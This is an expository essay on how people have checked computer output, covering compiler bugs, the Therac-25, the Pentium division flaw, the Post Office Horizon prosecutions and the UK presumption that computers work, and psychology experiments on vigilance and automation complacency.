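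*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus et al., 1957) describes a programmer who wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The answers were wrong, so the programmer studied them, found the mistake in one of the 47 statements, and corrected it without tracing the machine's steps. Writing the instructions by hand might have taken three days, and reading all 1,000 would have used up some of the time saved.

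Users skipped this check even though the FORTRAN compiler had bugs. Backus recalled that telegrams, letters and phone calls reporting them came from all over the country, and his team sent correction cards to every customer. Even so, by the fall of 1958 FORTRAN was producing more than half the instructions for about 66 IBM 704s.

Test runs probably made this tolerable. If a program gives the right answer to a problem with a known answer, the program and the compiler are probably both correct, at least for that problem. But when the answer is wrong, an error in the compiler looks like the programmer's own mistake, much as errors in the British Post Office's Horizon system later looked like missing money.

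At Lockheed in Georgia, the same program sometimes compiled and sometimes didn't, which made it easier to tell a hardware fault from a compiler bug. *Story by John Van Gardner* describes adding up all the words in memory after each stage of compiling, then comparing the totals from a good run and a bad run to find the stage where the bad one went wrong. A compiler bug would normally have produced the same totals every time. McJones's *History of FORTRAN and FORTRAN II* attributes the fault to hardware.

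### Finding compiler bugs with random programs

Compilers improved, but they still contained many errors half a century later. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Nobody knows in advance what such a program should output, so the researchers compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If the program prints 17 when built with four of the compilers and 12 when built with a fifth, at least one compiler has made a mistake.

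"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) describes three years of testing that uncovered more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and compiled others incorrectly without warning.

The number of bugs doesn't show how often a compiler miscompiles an ordinary program, because random programs combine features in ways that people rarely would. For most programmers, reading the compiled code would still take far more time than it saved. But fixing a compiler bug protects everyone who uses that compiler, so checking once on behalf of them all can be worthwhile.

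### The Therac-25

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one for electron treatment, and a turntable moved a metal target into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient received a huge dose.

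On an earlier model, the Therac-20, separate circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake, and changed it to "e" for electron. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it could miss a correction that the operator finished during that time. The screen showed the right treatment and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam was still at X-ray strength. Two patients received fatal overdoses this way within a month. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault until the operator and the hospital's physicist worked out that it depended on typing quickly.

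The Therac-20's software contained the same error, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. At the University of Chicago, new students using a Therac-20 sometimes blew its fuses three times a week. Nobody recognized this as a software fault until a physicist there investigated after the Texas accidents.

In terms of the cost rule, the interlocks gave the Therac-20 a high d, which hid the software's p. Anyone who looked only at injuries could conclude that the software was safe. Counting the blown fuses as possible software errors would have led to a very different conclusion.

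AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis. It assumed that testing had reduced them, that software doesn't wear out, and that computer errors come from faulty parts or random disturbances. It estimated the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion.

After an overdose in Ontario in July 1985, AECL suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position. It changed the design and said the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer, but the overdoses continued. The last one, in January 1987, involved a different bug from the one behind the Texas deaths, so correcting the earlier bug would not have prevented it. A counter in the software returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the software skip a check of the turntable.

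In February 1987 AECL announced a set of changes that included a new hardware circuit to detect an unsafe level of radiation and shut off the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as independent protection against many hardware failures and software errors, including ones nobody had found yet.

The Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors. Leveson and Turner say that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as failing to plan for a situation. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that many engineers still had great confidence in software. Software often controlled the hardware backups that remained, which made them more likely to fail along with the systems they protected.

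### Twenty-seven programs for one task

A second program written by someone else might reveal a mistake in the first. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in their experiment with 27 student programs. Each program determined from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. In each of a million tests, the experimenters compared 241 results from each program with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

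Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. Most were more reliable than their programmers had estimated. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and at least three failed together on 704. If the programs had failed independently, the expected numbers would have been about 126 and less than one.

The published counts also show how much using more than one program would have helped. The table gives averages over every possible choice of two or three of the 27 programs.

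| Arrangement | Failures per million tests if independent | Actual failures per million tests |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
| Two programs, both wrong | 0.4 | 13 |
| Three programs, at least two wrong | 1.1 | 37 |

Voting among three programs would have cut failures about 19-fold, instead of more than 600-fold. That is still a large improvement. Comparing just two programs would have exposed about 98% of one program's failures. These averages depend heavily on one poor program, which accounted for half of the failures. They also include cases where two programs failed on the same input but gave different wrong answers, and a comparison could have caught those failures.

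Some systems only need to detect that two programs disagree. Knight and Leveson mention the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

The shared mistakes were often subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact mathematics this works for the angles in the task, but the cosines of 0° and 0.1° differ by only about 0.0000015, so a program with limited precision can treat the two angles as equal. The program also had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. If they do, the angle between them is either 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two.

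About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. They didn't think the specification caused the shared faults. They suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that compilers and tests remove most of the slips that only one person makes but leave the common misunderstandings. If the second explanation is right, checking can make the remaining errors more correlated than the original ones.

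Supporters of multi-version programming criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied that some of these critics had described it inaccurately (*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*). Their original paper had already answered the objection that students aren't professionals. The program written by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others, and all the common faults they analyzed involved programs from both universities.

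They also cautioned that the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and that the result might not hold for other tasks. They claimed only that the method, which could still work, may be less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently.

### The Pentium division bug

Processors can have design faults as well. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of prime numbers such as 11 and 13. In June 1994, soon after he added a computer with Intel's new Pentium processor to the others he was using, he noticed that his results were inconsistent. It took him until October to rule out other causes, such as a mistake in his program.

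The Pentium did division using a lookup table, and five entries in the table were missing. Most divisions never used them. But 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 is about 1.33382, and the faulty chip gave about 1.33374. Multiplying the chip's unrounded answer by 3,145,727 gives 4,195,579, which is 256 too small. ORDVAC's old test of multiplying back would have revealed this error, but repeating the division on another Pentium would not have, because both chips had the same table.

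Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would get a wrong result once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers with the chip, estimated once every 24 days for some users. The companies assumed different things about how many divisions people did and which numbers they used. Even at Intel's rate, two million users would have had about 74 wrong results a year, and most of those affected would never have known.

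Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed one. In December 1994 it offered them to everyone and set aside $475 million for the cost. Nicely had found the fault because his work included a comparison that most users had no reason to make.

### Why software worked without proof

Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, had spent much of his career on methods for proving programs correct. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) admits that the danger from software errors had turned out to be much smaller than researchers had predicted. Programs reached customers with an estimated one to ten errors per thousand lines. Yet telephone exchanges ran on programs of ten million lines, which at that rate would contain at least 10,000 errors. One study linked several thousand deaths to dependence on computers, but only about ten were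 due to software errors, and most of those came from wrong doses in radiation therapy.

Hoare credited careful management, testing, debugging, over-engineering and ideas from programming research for software's reliability. Experienced colleagues reviewed each stage of a project, and compilers automatically rejected many kinds of inconsistent code. Hoare thought tests were valuable mainly because they revealed weaknesses in how people wrote programs, much as a few bad items in a sampling inspection can show that the whole process needs attention. But Regehr, a co-author of the Csmith paper, points out that tests cover only a tiny fraction of the paths a program can take.

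Hoare explained why the many errors left in software did so little harm by comparing errors to two kinds of mosquito. People soon swat the kind that bites immediately, which leaves the kind that hardly ever bites. If users find 100 new errors a year, and each would recur only once in 5,000 years, the program must contain about 500,000 such errors. Correcting every error that users found would remove only a fifth of them in 1,000 years, and each correction could introduce a new one. Hoare concluded that at some point it is better to leave such errors uncorrected.

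This was a conjecture, but it would explain how Csmith could find hundreds of bugs in compilers that served most people well. It has limits, though. The Therac-25 error triggered by fast typing was rare at first but became more likely as operators gained experience and typed faster. Hoare's conclusion also depends on errors doing little harm, which was not true of errors in radiation doses.

Over-engineering added many checks. Programs tested whether incoming messages were plausible, and separate programs called *software audits* looked for suspicious entries in a system's tables and reset them to safe values. Audits could lengthen the time between crashes from hours to months. Losing an occasional call this way was acceptable in a telephone exchange, but Hoare warned against doing the same in air traffic control. Programmers had stopped reading machine instructions, but they had computers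 do far more checking than before.

Surfing Complexity's *How did software get so reliable without proof?* objects that Hoare overlooked the people who keep software running and mentioned operators only as a source of error. The Therac-25 case supports this objection, since an operator and a physicist worked out how to reproduce the fault.

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that proof was the wrong goal for large programs. They said mathematicians trust a theorem only after other people have read the proof, discussed it and used the result in their own work. A proof that a 300-line program is correct might run to 20,000 lines. Nobody would want to read that, so programmers would have to accept the computer's result on faith.

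They also warned that people who feel sure a structure is right tend to remove its redundancies, so that when it does fail, it fails badly. They called this the Titanic effect. The designers of the programming language Euclid had already left out special provisions for handling errors because they expected every program to be proved correct. AECL had no such proof for the Therac-25, but it too removed protections because it trusted the software.

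De Millo, Lipton and Perlis went too far in predicting that no real program would ever pass an automatic verifier. By 2011, the developers of the C compiler CompCert had proved its central parts correct with a computer-checked proof. When Yang and colleagues tested it with Csmith, the wrong translations they found came from parts the proof didn't cover. Nobody needs to read every line of such a proof, but someone still has to check that it proves what the compiler's users need.

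## Reconciliation and the legal presumption that computers work, 1984 to 2026

Most people who depend on a program can't read its code, let alone prove it correct. But if the program keeps accounts, they can compare its figures with something outside the computer, such as the cash in a drawer. Accountants call this *reconciliation*: comparing two separately kept records of the same transactions and explaining every difference. Unlike a control total, which follows one set of figures through a process, reconciliation needs two sets with separate origins.

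### A branch that is £250 short

Suppose a small post office opens with £5,000 in cash. According to its computer, customers paid in £12,000 and the clerks paid out £10,400, so the drawer should contain £6,600 at closing time. The clerk counts £6,350. The missing £250 has at least five possible explanations.

| What happened | Is money really missing? | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk gave a customer £250 too much | Yes | The customer brings it back |
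| Someone stole £250 | Yes | A camera, or repeated losses on one person's shifts |
| A clerk typed a £50 deposit as £300 | No | The customer's deposit slip |
| The program recorded a £250 deposit twice | No | A log of what the clerk typed |
| The clerk overlooked some notes when counting | No | A second count |

The subtraction gives £250 in all five cases, which shows that something is wrong but not whether the problem is in the drawer or the computer. To find that out, someone needs a third record.

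The search is easier if people reconcile often. A branch with 200 transactions a day has only 200 to look through after a daily reconciliation, but about 5,000 after a monthly one. If nobody finds the explanation, someone has to bear the loss, and the dispute may end up in court, where the court has to decide how far to trust the computer's record. England and Wales reversed their rule on this in 2000.

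### Section 69 and its repeal

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer's output was admissible as evidence only if the party using it could show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault had not affected the output. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reprints the wording.

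This check could be quite superficial. In the 1993 shoplifting case *R v Shephard*, the House of Lords held that a store detective who was familiar with the tills could testify that they had been working. Such a witness would probably know if a till had broken down, but not if its program contained a design fault. Both c and d in the cost rule could therefore be low.

The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. Its report on hearsay gave several reasons. It thought most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by wrong data, which section 69 did little to address. Computer systems were becoming too complicated for anyone to certify. The party using a document had often received it from someone else's computer, such as a bank's, and couldn't vouch for that machine. The section was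 also inconsistent, because it applied to a printout used as evidence but not to one that an expert relied on in forming an opinion.

These were reasonable objections to a check that was a burden in every case and rarely caught anything. The Commission was content to rely instead on an older presumption that mechanical instruments were working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Judges had applied it to devices such as speedometers and traffic lights.

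Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly. The presumption is rebuttable, so if the defense can show that the software may not have been working properly, the prosecution has to prove that it was.

Critics say the Commission generalized from simple devices. A traffic light has only a few states, and drivers soon notice if it goes dark or sticks on red. An accounting program can produce a wrong balance that looks like a correct one. The program may also have a design fault even when it is "operating correctly". The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* says the presumption was based on incorrect conclusions by the Commission.

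By 1997 the Therac-25 accidents and the Pentium division bug had already cast doubt on the Commission's claim about obvious errors.

### Horizon and the extra £24,000

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu's British subsidiary, across its branches. *Subpostmasters* ran most of the branches. They were self-employed and often ran a shop on the same premises.

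One of Horizon's bugs is named after Dalmellington, a town in Scotland. In October 2015 a subpostmistress there was transferring £8,000 in cash from her main branch to a smaller outreach branch. After she recorded the cash as received, the screen stayed open, so she pressed "Enter" three more times. Horizon recorded another £8,000 each time, for a total of £32,000. She had only £8,000 in cash, so Horizon showed a shortfall of £24,000.

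A third record could settle this case, because the main branch had sent £8,000 only once. Fujitsu looked for other cases and found 112 occurrences over about five years. Either the Post Office or the subpostmaster had already corrected most of them, and the bug did harm mainly when nobody compared the records.

Under their standard contract, subpostmasters had to make good any losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error. In practice, the Post Office demanded payment for shortfalls in general. Until the Post Office removed the option in 2005, subpostmasters could put a disputed amount in a separate suspense account while someone looked into it. After that, they had to pay the difference or agree to settle it later before Horizon would let them start the next accounting period. Some declared cash they didn't have so that they could open the next morning, and the Post Office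 prosecuted them for false accounting.

The cost rule assumes that whoever pays for a check also bears the loss from an error. With Horizon, the Post Office would have paid for an investigation, but without one the subpostmaster paid for the error. The Post Office could even gain from an error, since it collected the subpostmaster's payment. It therefore had much less reason to check than the cost rule implies.

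The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. The rate rose from about eight a year to about 55. Like the fuses that kept blowing on the Therac-20, this increase was a possible sign of a software fault. But someone who already trusted Horizon could conclude that it was catching thieves who would previously have gone undetected.

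### Why subpostmasters couldn't rebut the presumption

A defendant who wanted to challenge Horizon needed evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held almost all of it. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors and detailed records of what each branch had entered. Subpostmasters saw only their own branch's reports. Many who phoned the helpline recalled being told that nobody else had the problem, so they couldn't find out how common the errors were.

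In 2010 another bug caused mismatches in the accounts of about 60 branches. Notes from a meeting of Post Office and Fujitsu staff include a warning that telling the branches could affect legal cases in which people were disputing Horizon's data. That autumn, Seema Misra, a subpostmistress in Surrey, went on trial for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon, but the jury never heard about this bug, and the judge sent her to prison for 15 months.

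Horizon's accuracy on nearly all transactions was much weaker evidence against a particular subpostmaster than it seemed. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and a bug creates a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 balances. That makes about 14 false shortfalls a year. If there are also 14 real thefts of a similar size, half of the shortfalls under investigation are false, even though the system is right 99.99% of the time. Courts see the results that somebody disputes, and errors are much more common among those than among the computer's results overall.

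### The judgment of 2019 and the inquiry

In 2019 a group of 555 claimants led by Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, won two rulings in the High Court. In March Mr Justice Fraser rejected the Post Office's view that the standard contract made subpostmasters liable for shortfalls regardless of fault. In December he found that Horizon's bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter those accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. He described the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, as "not remotely robust".

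An Act passed on May 24, 2024 quashed hundreds of convictions without individual appeals. In July 2025 a public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report, which covered the human impact and compensation. It found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. It also found that some senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the first version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office kept up the fiction that its data was always accurate.

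### How much the presumption mattered

The Ministry of Justice says the Horizon scandal "highlighted starkly" the limits of the presumption. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and former director of the civil rights group Liberty, went further and said the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases (quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*). The Court of Appeal had described something similar when it quashed 39 convictions in 2021. It said the Post Office had treated a shortfall on Horizon as a definite loss and left defendants to prove otherwise.

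Others put more weight on the Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew, which was one of the main grounds for the 2021 decision. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose evidence that might help the defense. If they had, many defendants could have rebutted the presumption or avoided a trial. Many subpostmasters also pleaded guilty, often to false accounting in the hope of avoiding a theft charge, so no court tested the Horizon evidence in their cases. At Misra's trial, the prosecution called a Fujitsu engineer to defend the system instead of relying only on the presumption.

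These two explanations are compatible. The presumption meant that defendants first had to find evidence of a fault, and the lack of disclosure kept them from getting it. Section 69 would at least have made the prosecution produce evidence first, but a Fujitsu engineer willing to vouch for Horizon might well have satisfied it.

Prosecutions involving Capture, an older Post Office program, are some evidence that section 69 could do little. Some branches used this accounting software, which came on floppy disks, before Horizon. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has campaigned for its users, told the Lords that the disks were corrupted and "the program was wrong", according to Parallel Parliament. He put the number of cases at fewer than 30. Section 69 was still in force when Capture was in use during the 1990s, but it didn't prevent the prosecutions. It may have kept other weak cases out of court,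 though nobody knows how many.

The Capture cases are still going on. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reported in June that the Post Office opposed the first one to reach the Court of Appeal, although an influential group told it there was a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe.

### Which computers should need proof?

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. It wanted any reform to be narrower than section 69, which it said could now cover everything from a bank's accounting software to text messages. The reform would apply only to evidence generated by software, including AI. Its examples were Horizon, programs that detect fraud or plagiarism, and automated reports based on what hospital staff enter into handheld devices. It would exclude evidence that a device merely captures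 or records, such as messages, photographs, breathalyzer readings and data extracted from phones.

Much accounting evidence is both a record of what a person entered and a product of the software. Each of the four receipts at Dalmellington looked like a record of what the subpostmistress had entered, and three were false only because the program had failed to close the screen. The Ministry listed Horizon by name, but the distinction would be harder to apply to a system that nobody suspects yet.

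PROBabLE Futures (2025), a university research project on AI in criminal justice, called both section 69 and the presumption outdated. It proposed three tiers of scrutiny, similar to risk-based monitoring of clinical trials. CILEX's *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025), a response from a professional body for lawyers, predicted that if the presumption were removed, standard forms of proof would soon develop and the burden would probably shrink.

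Several years earlier, a group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall had suggested a cheaper first step. The party relying on a computer would first disclose its known bugs, its security standards and the results of any audits. It would have to prove more only if those gave cause for concern. Such a rule would have required the Post Office to disclose Horizon's error log, though it would still have depended on the Post Office's honesty.

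The Solicitors Journal mentions revelations in August 2025 that the courts service had covered up a bug in its own software that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or apparently missing.

### The Lords debates and the procedure rules

On February 11, 2026, Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have reinstated section 69. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from a law reform charity, supported requirements of this kind and pointed to the growing risk from AI and deepfakes. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had campaigned for subpostmasters for years, argued that computer evidence is hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it says, and courts admit it only under certain conditions. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the justice minister, Baroness Levitt,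 suggested there might be another way forward.

By the next debate, on March 10, peers understood that the government planned to use the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Arbuthnot asked for the same in civil cases and complained that the "absurdity" of presuming computers reliable would remain. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, called the plan a "quick fix" and asked how someone could prove a computer had made a mistake without proper access to the system.

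The bill became law on April 29, according to UK Parliament's *Royal Assent* (2026), apparently without changing the presumption. Two days later, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee considered draft rules to encourage compliance with "existing statutory conditions for admissibility", according to its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026). So the draft would enforce the current law and leave the presumption in place.

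The draft concerned two sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 117 deals with business records and lets a court exclude a record if its reliability is doubtful. Under section 129, if a computer's statement depends on information that a person supplied, the prosecution must prove that the information was accurate. But section 129 expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set, so it mainly checks the input. At Dalmellington the input was correct, because £8,000 had arrived, and Horizon went wrong afterwards. A court could exclude a record with an error like that under section 117, but only if someone gave it a reason to doubt the record.

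The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record its concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case involving computer evidence. The Ministry had made a similar point about driving offenses, which courts handle in large numbers. If 500,000 cases a year each needed a £200 certificate, the certificates would cost £100 million a year, mostly for computers that nobody had reason to doubt. Lord Beamish says the Post Office spent more than that defending Horizon. The comparison is a reason to spend more on checking the few systems that can produce many false accusations, and less on checking the rest.

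The committee approved the draft, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), didn't amend the part on hearsay, where the new provisions would go. The presumption was still in place when most of those rules took effect on October 5, 2026.

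The United States has also been slow to settle the question. A proposed federal evidence rule, Rule 707, would apply the standards for expert testimony to some machine-generated evidence when no expert presents it. The version published for comment exempted simple scientific instruments, for which the English presumption makes most sense. In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (May 2026), the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended no action yet and said it would study a revised version.

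### Synapse and the missing deposits

In the Horizon prosecutions, the Post Office treated its computer ledger as correct and made subpostmasters explain any difference between it and the cash they held. When the American company Synapse collapsed in 2024, nobody could agree which ledger of customers' money was right.

Synapse connected financial apps with banks. Customers' deposits were pooled in an account at a bank. The bank knew how much was in the pool, and Synapse's ledger was supposed to show how much belonged to each customer. If the ledger lists three customers with $100, $200 and $300, but the pool holds only $510, comparing the totals reveals a $90 shortfall. It doesn't show whether the money went to another bank, whether Synapse recorded a deposit twice, or which customer should bear the loss.

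Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, and in May its main partner bank, Evolve, lost access to Synapse's records and froze accounts. More than 100,000 people couldn't withdraw their money, about $265 million in total. The court-appointed trustee, Jelena McWilliams, estimated that the banks held between $65 million and $96 million less than customers were owed. The range was wide because the records were so bad. Synapse and Evolve blamed each other. Federal deposit insurance didn't cover the shortfall because it pays out only when a bank fails, and none had.

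In September 2024 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, proposed a rule for many pooled accounts of this kind. Banks would have to keep records of what each customer owned and reconcile them at least daily. A bank could let another company maintain the records only if the bank had direct and continuous access to them, even if that company went bankrupt. Someone independent would also have to check the records periodically.

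Britain has gone further with payment companies, which also hold customers' money outside ordinary bank accounts. Its Financial Conduct Authority found that payment companies that became insolvent between 2018 and 2023 were missing an average of 65% of their customers' money. Since May 2026, rules have required these companies to check every business day that their own records match each other and the bank's records. They must also report to the regulator monthly, and most need an annual audit.

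## Experiments on people who oversee reliable machines, 1948 to 2022

A regulator can make a payment company compare its records daily, but the comparison helps only if somebody notices the errors. Since the 1940s, psychologists have tested how well people notice rare events and mistakes by machines that are usually right. People often do badly, and there are two main explanations.

People who oversee reliable machines may check less because errors are now too rare to justify the effort, which is consistent with the cost rule. Or their attention may fail even though they are trying and the error is worth catching. These explanations predict different experimental results. If people are saving effort, they should start checking again when the machine gets worse or more is at stake. If their attention is failing, an organization can't rely on them to catch errors even when checking is clearly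 worthwhile.

| What the experimenter does | If people are saving effort | If attention is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards people for catching errors | They catch more | They catch about as many as before |
| Gives them nothing else to do | They catch more, because watching costs them less | They still miss errors, perhaps more out of boredom |
| Keeps errors equally frequent for two hours | They catch the same share throughout | They catch fewer as time passes |

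The last test is less conclusive than it seems, because concentrating becomes more tiring over time. Someone who stops concentrating after an hour may also be saving effort.

### Two hours in front of a clock

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth helped study how long Britain's airborne radar operators should stay on watch. In 1948 he published an experiment on British military personnel. For two hours, each person watched a clock-like device whose hand moved in equal steps, and had to report whenever it made a double step. Detection fell by 10% to 15% within the first half hour, according to Voss's *Waved Through*, an essay on reviewing computer code. People also took longer to respond.

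Psychologists call this *vigilance decline*. The double steps came as often at the end as at the beginning, so people had just as much reason to watch, which suggests that their attention was failing. Mackworth found that people did better with shorter sessions, breaks, feedback on their performance and, for a while, amphetamines. Most of these findings are consistent with tiredness, though feedback may also have made people try harder.

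A double step was visible only for a moment, whereas a clerk can keep looking at a payslip. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between brief signals and medical scans, which remain visible until the expert moves on. Vigilance decline is therefore better evidence about guards and pilots than about clerks.

### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge applied this research to industrial plants run by computers. Designers often regarded operators as unreliable, so they automated everything they could. Operators were left to do the tasks the designers didn't know how to automate, watch the machine, and take over if it failed.

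Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to both parts of that job. Even a motivated person can't stay attentive for long when almost nothing happens, as Mackworth had found. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and the operator needs them most when something unusual has gone wrong.

The obvious remedies have their own problems. An alarm can monitor the machine, but someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Managers can require operators to write down readings, but people can copy numbers without taking in what they mean. If a computer makes the decisions because it is faster or uses more information, the operator can't redo its work in time and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

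### Steady and varying reliability

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how people watch an automated system while doing other work. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system looked for malfunctions and missed some of them. The system caught the same share of malfunctions throughout for some participants, and switched between a high share and a low one every ten minutes for others.

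After about 20 minutes, people with the steady system were substantially worse at noticing its failures. Parasuraman and colleagues described this as the first experimental evidence of the performance effects of *automation complacency*, or reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually been right.

When people only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the system's reliability was steady. This supports the idea that people were saving effort, since someone who is also steering has to look away from the steering each time they check the gauges.

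### Rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked untrained observers to search pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. The observers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. This is the *rare-target effect*, which researchers usually call the low-prevalence effect.

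Because of this effect, p and d in the cost rule aren't independent when a person does the checking. As errors become rarer, the checker catches a smaller share of them. An office that measured its checkers when errors were common would overestimate the share they catch once errors are rare.

Wolfe's team suggested that people who keep correctly answering "no target" start ending their searches too soon. Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often did see the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among pictures of toys, clothing, birds, fruit and vegetables. Half could press another key to reverse their previous answer.

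| Pictures containing a tool | Missed by people who couldn't correct answers | Missed by people who could, before corrections | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When tools were rarest, letting people correct their last answer removed more than 60% of the misses. In these cases people had searched and seen the tool but pressed the wrong key, and an undo key is a simple remedy. People without an undo key also slowed down after a miss, although nobody had told them they had missed a tool, which suggests that they often knew.

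The experiment was small, with ten people in each group and only 20 tools per person in the rarest condition. People also answered in less than three seconds on average, whereas a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eyes as they searched for rare letters. Without the researchers' remedy, people missed 32% of the letters, and in more than half of these cases they had never looked directly at the letter, so many misses aren't slips.

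People seem to look for what they expect to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game with 78 kinds of illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people missed more of whichever kind of target was rarer even though the total number of targets stayed the same, so a general loss of alertness doesn't explain the pattern.

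Concentrating on common targets saves effort and finds the most items, but it is a bad strategy if the rare items, such as bombs, are more dangerous than the common ones, such as bottles of water.

### Wandering minds and rewards

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, looked for lapses of attention more directly. They analyzed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and in 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the program asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else.

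People whose minds had wandered missed more targets, and in most analyses this accounted for most of the rare-target effect. One analysis still found that rarity had a separate effect, and Dewis and colleagues concluded that mind-wandering and rarity probably both matter. The experiment can't show why people's minds wandered. They received £12 for taking part and may have let their attention drift because they had little to gain from finding another T.

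If people are saving effort, rewards should help, and to some extent they do. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people got better at finding rare targets when some targets earned a larger reward than others. But when rarity and reward had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger.

### Calculators that lied

In *When calculators lie* (2019), LaCour, Cantú and Davis tested whether people would notice a wrong answer right in front of them, whereas these search tasks required people to find something in a crowded picture. They gave students an on-screen calculator programmed to give false answers to certain problems, and counted a student as suspicious if the student repeated the calculation or entered the right answer anyway.

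In the first study, half of the 240 students had a calculator that added 15% to two answers. For 1,994 − 1,942, it displayed 60 instead of 52, and 20 of the 94 students who used it for this problem became suspicious. For 6,766 ÷ 12, it displayed 648 instead of about 564, and only 8 of 109 became suspicious.

In the second study, with another 120 students, the calculator added 120%. It now gave 114 for the subtraction, and 53 of 87 users became suspicious, but only 16 of 110 questioned the division. It also gave a negative answer to −9 × −7, and 30 of the 72 students who used it for that problem showed no suspicion.

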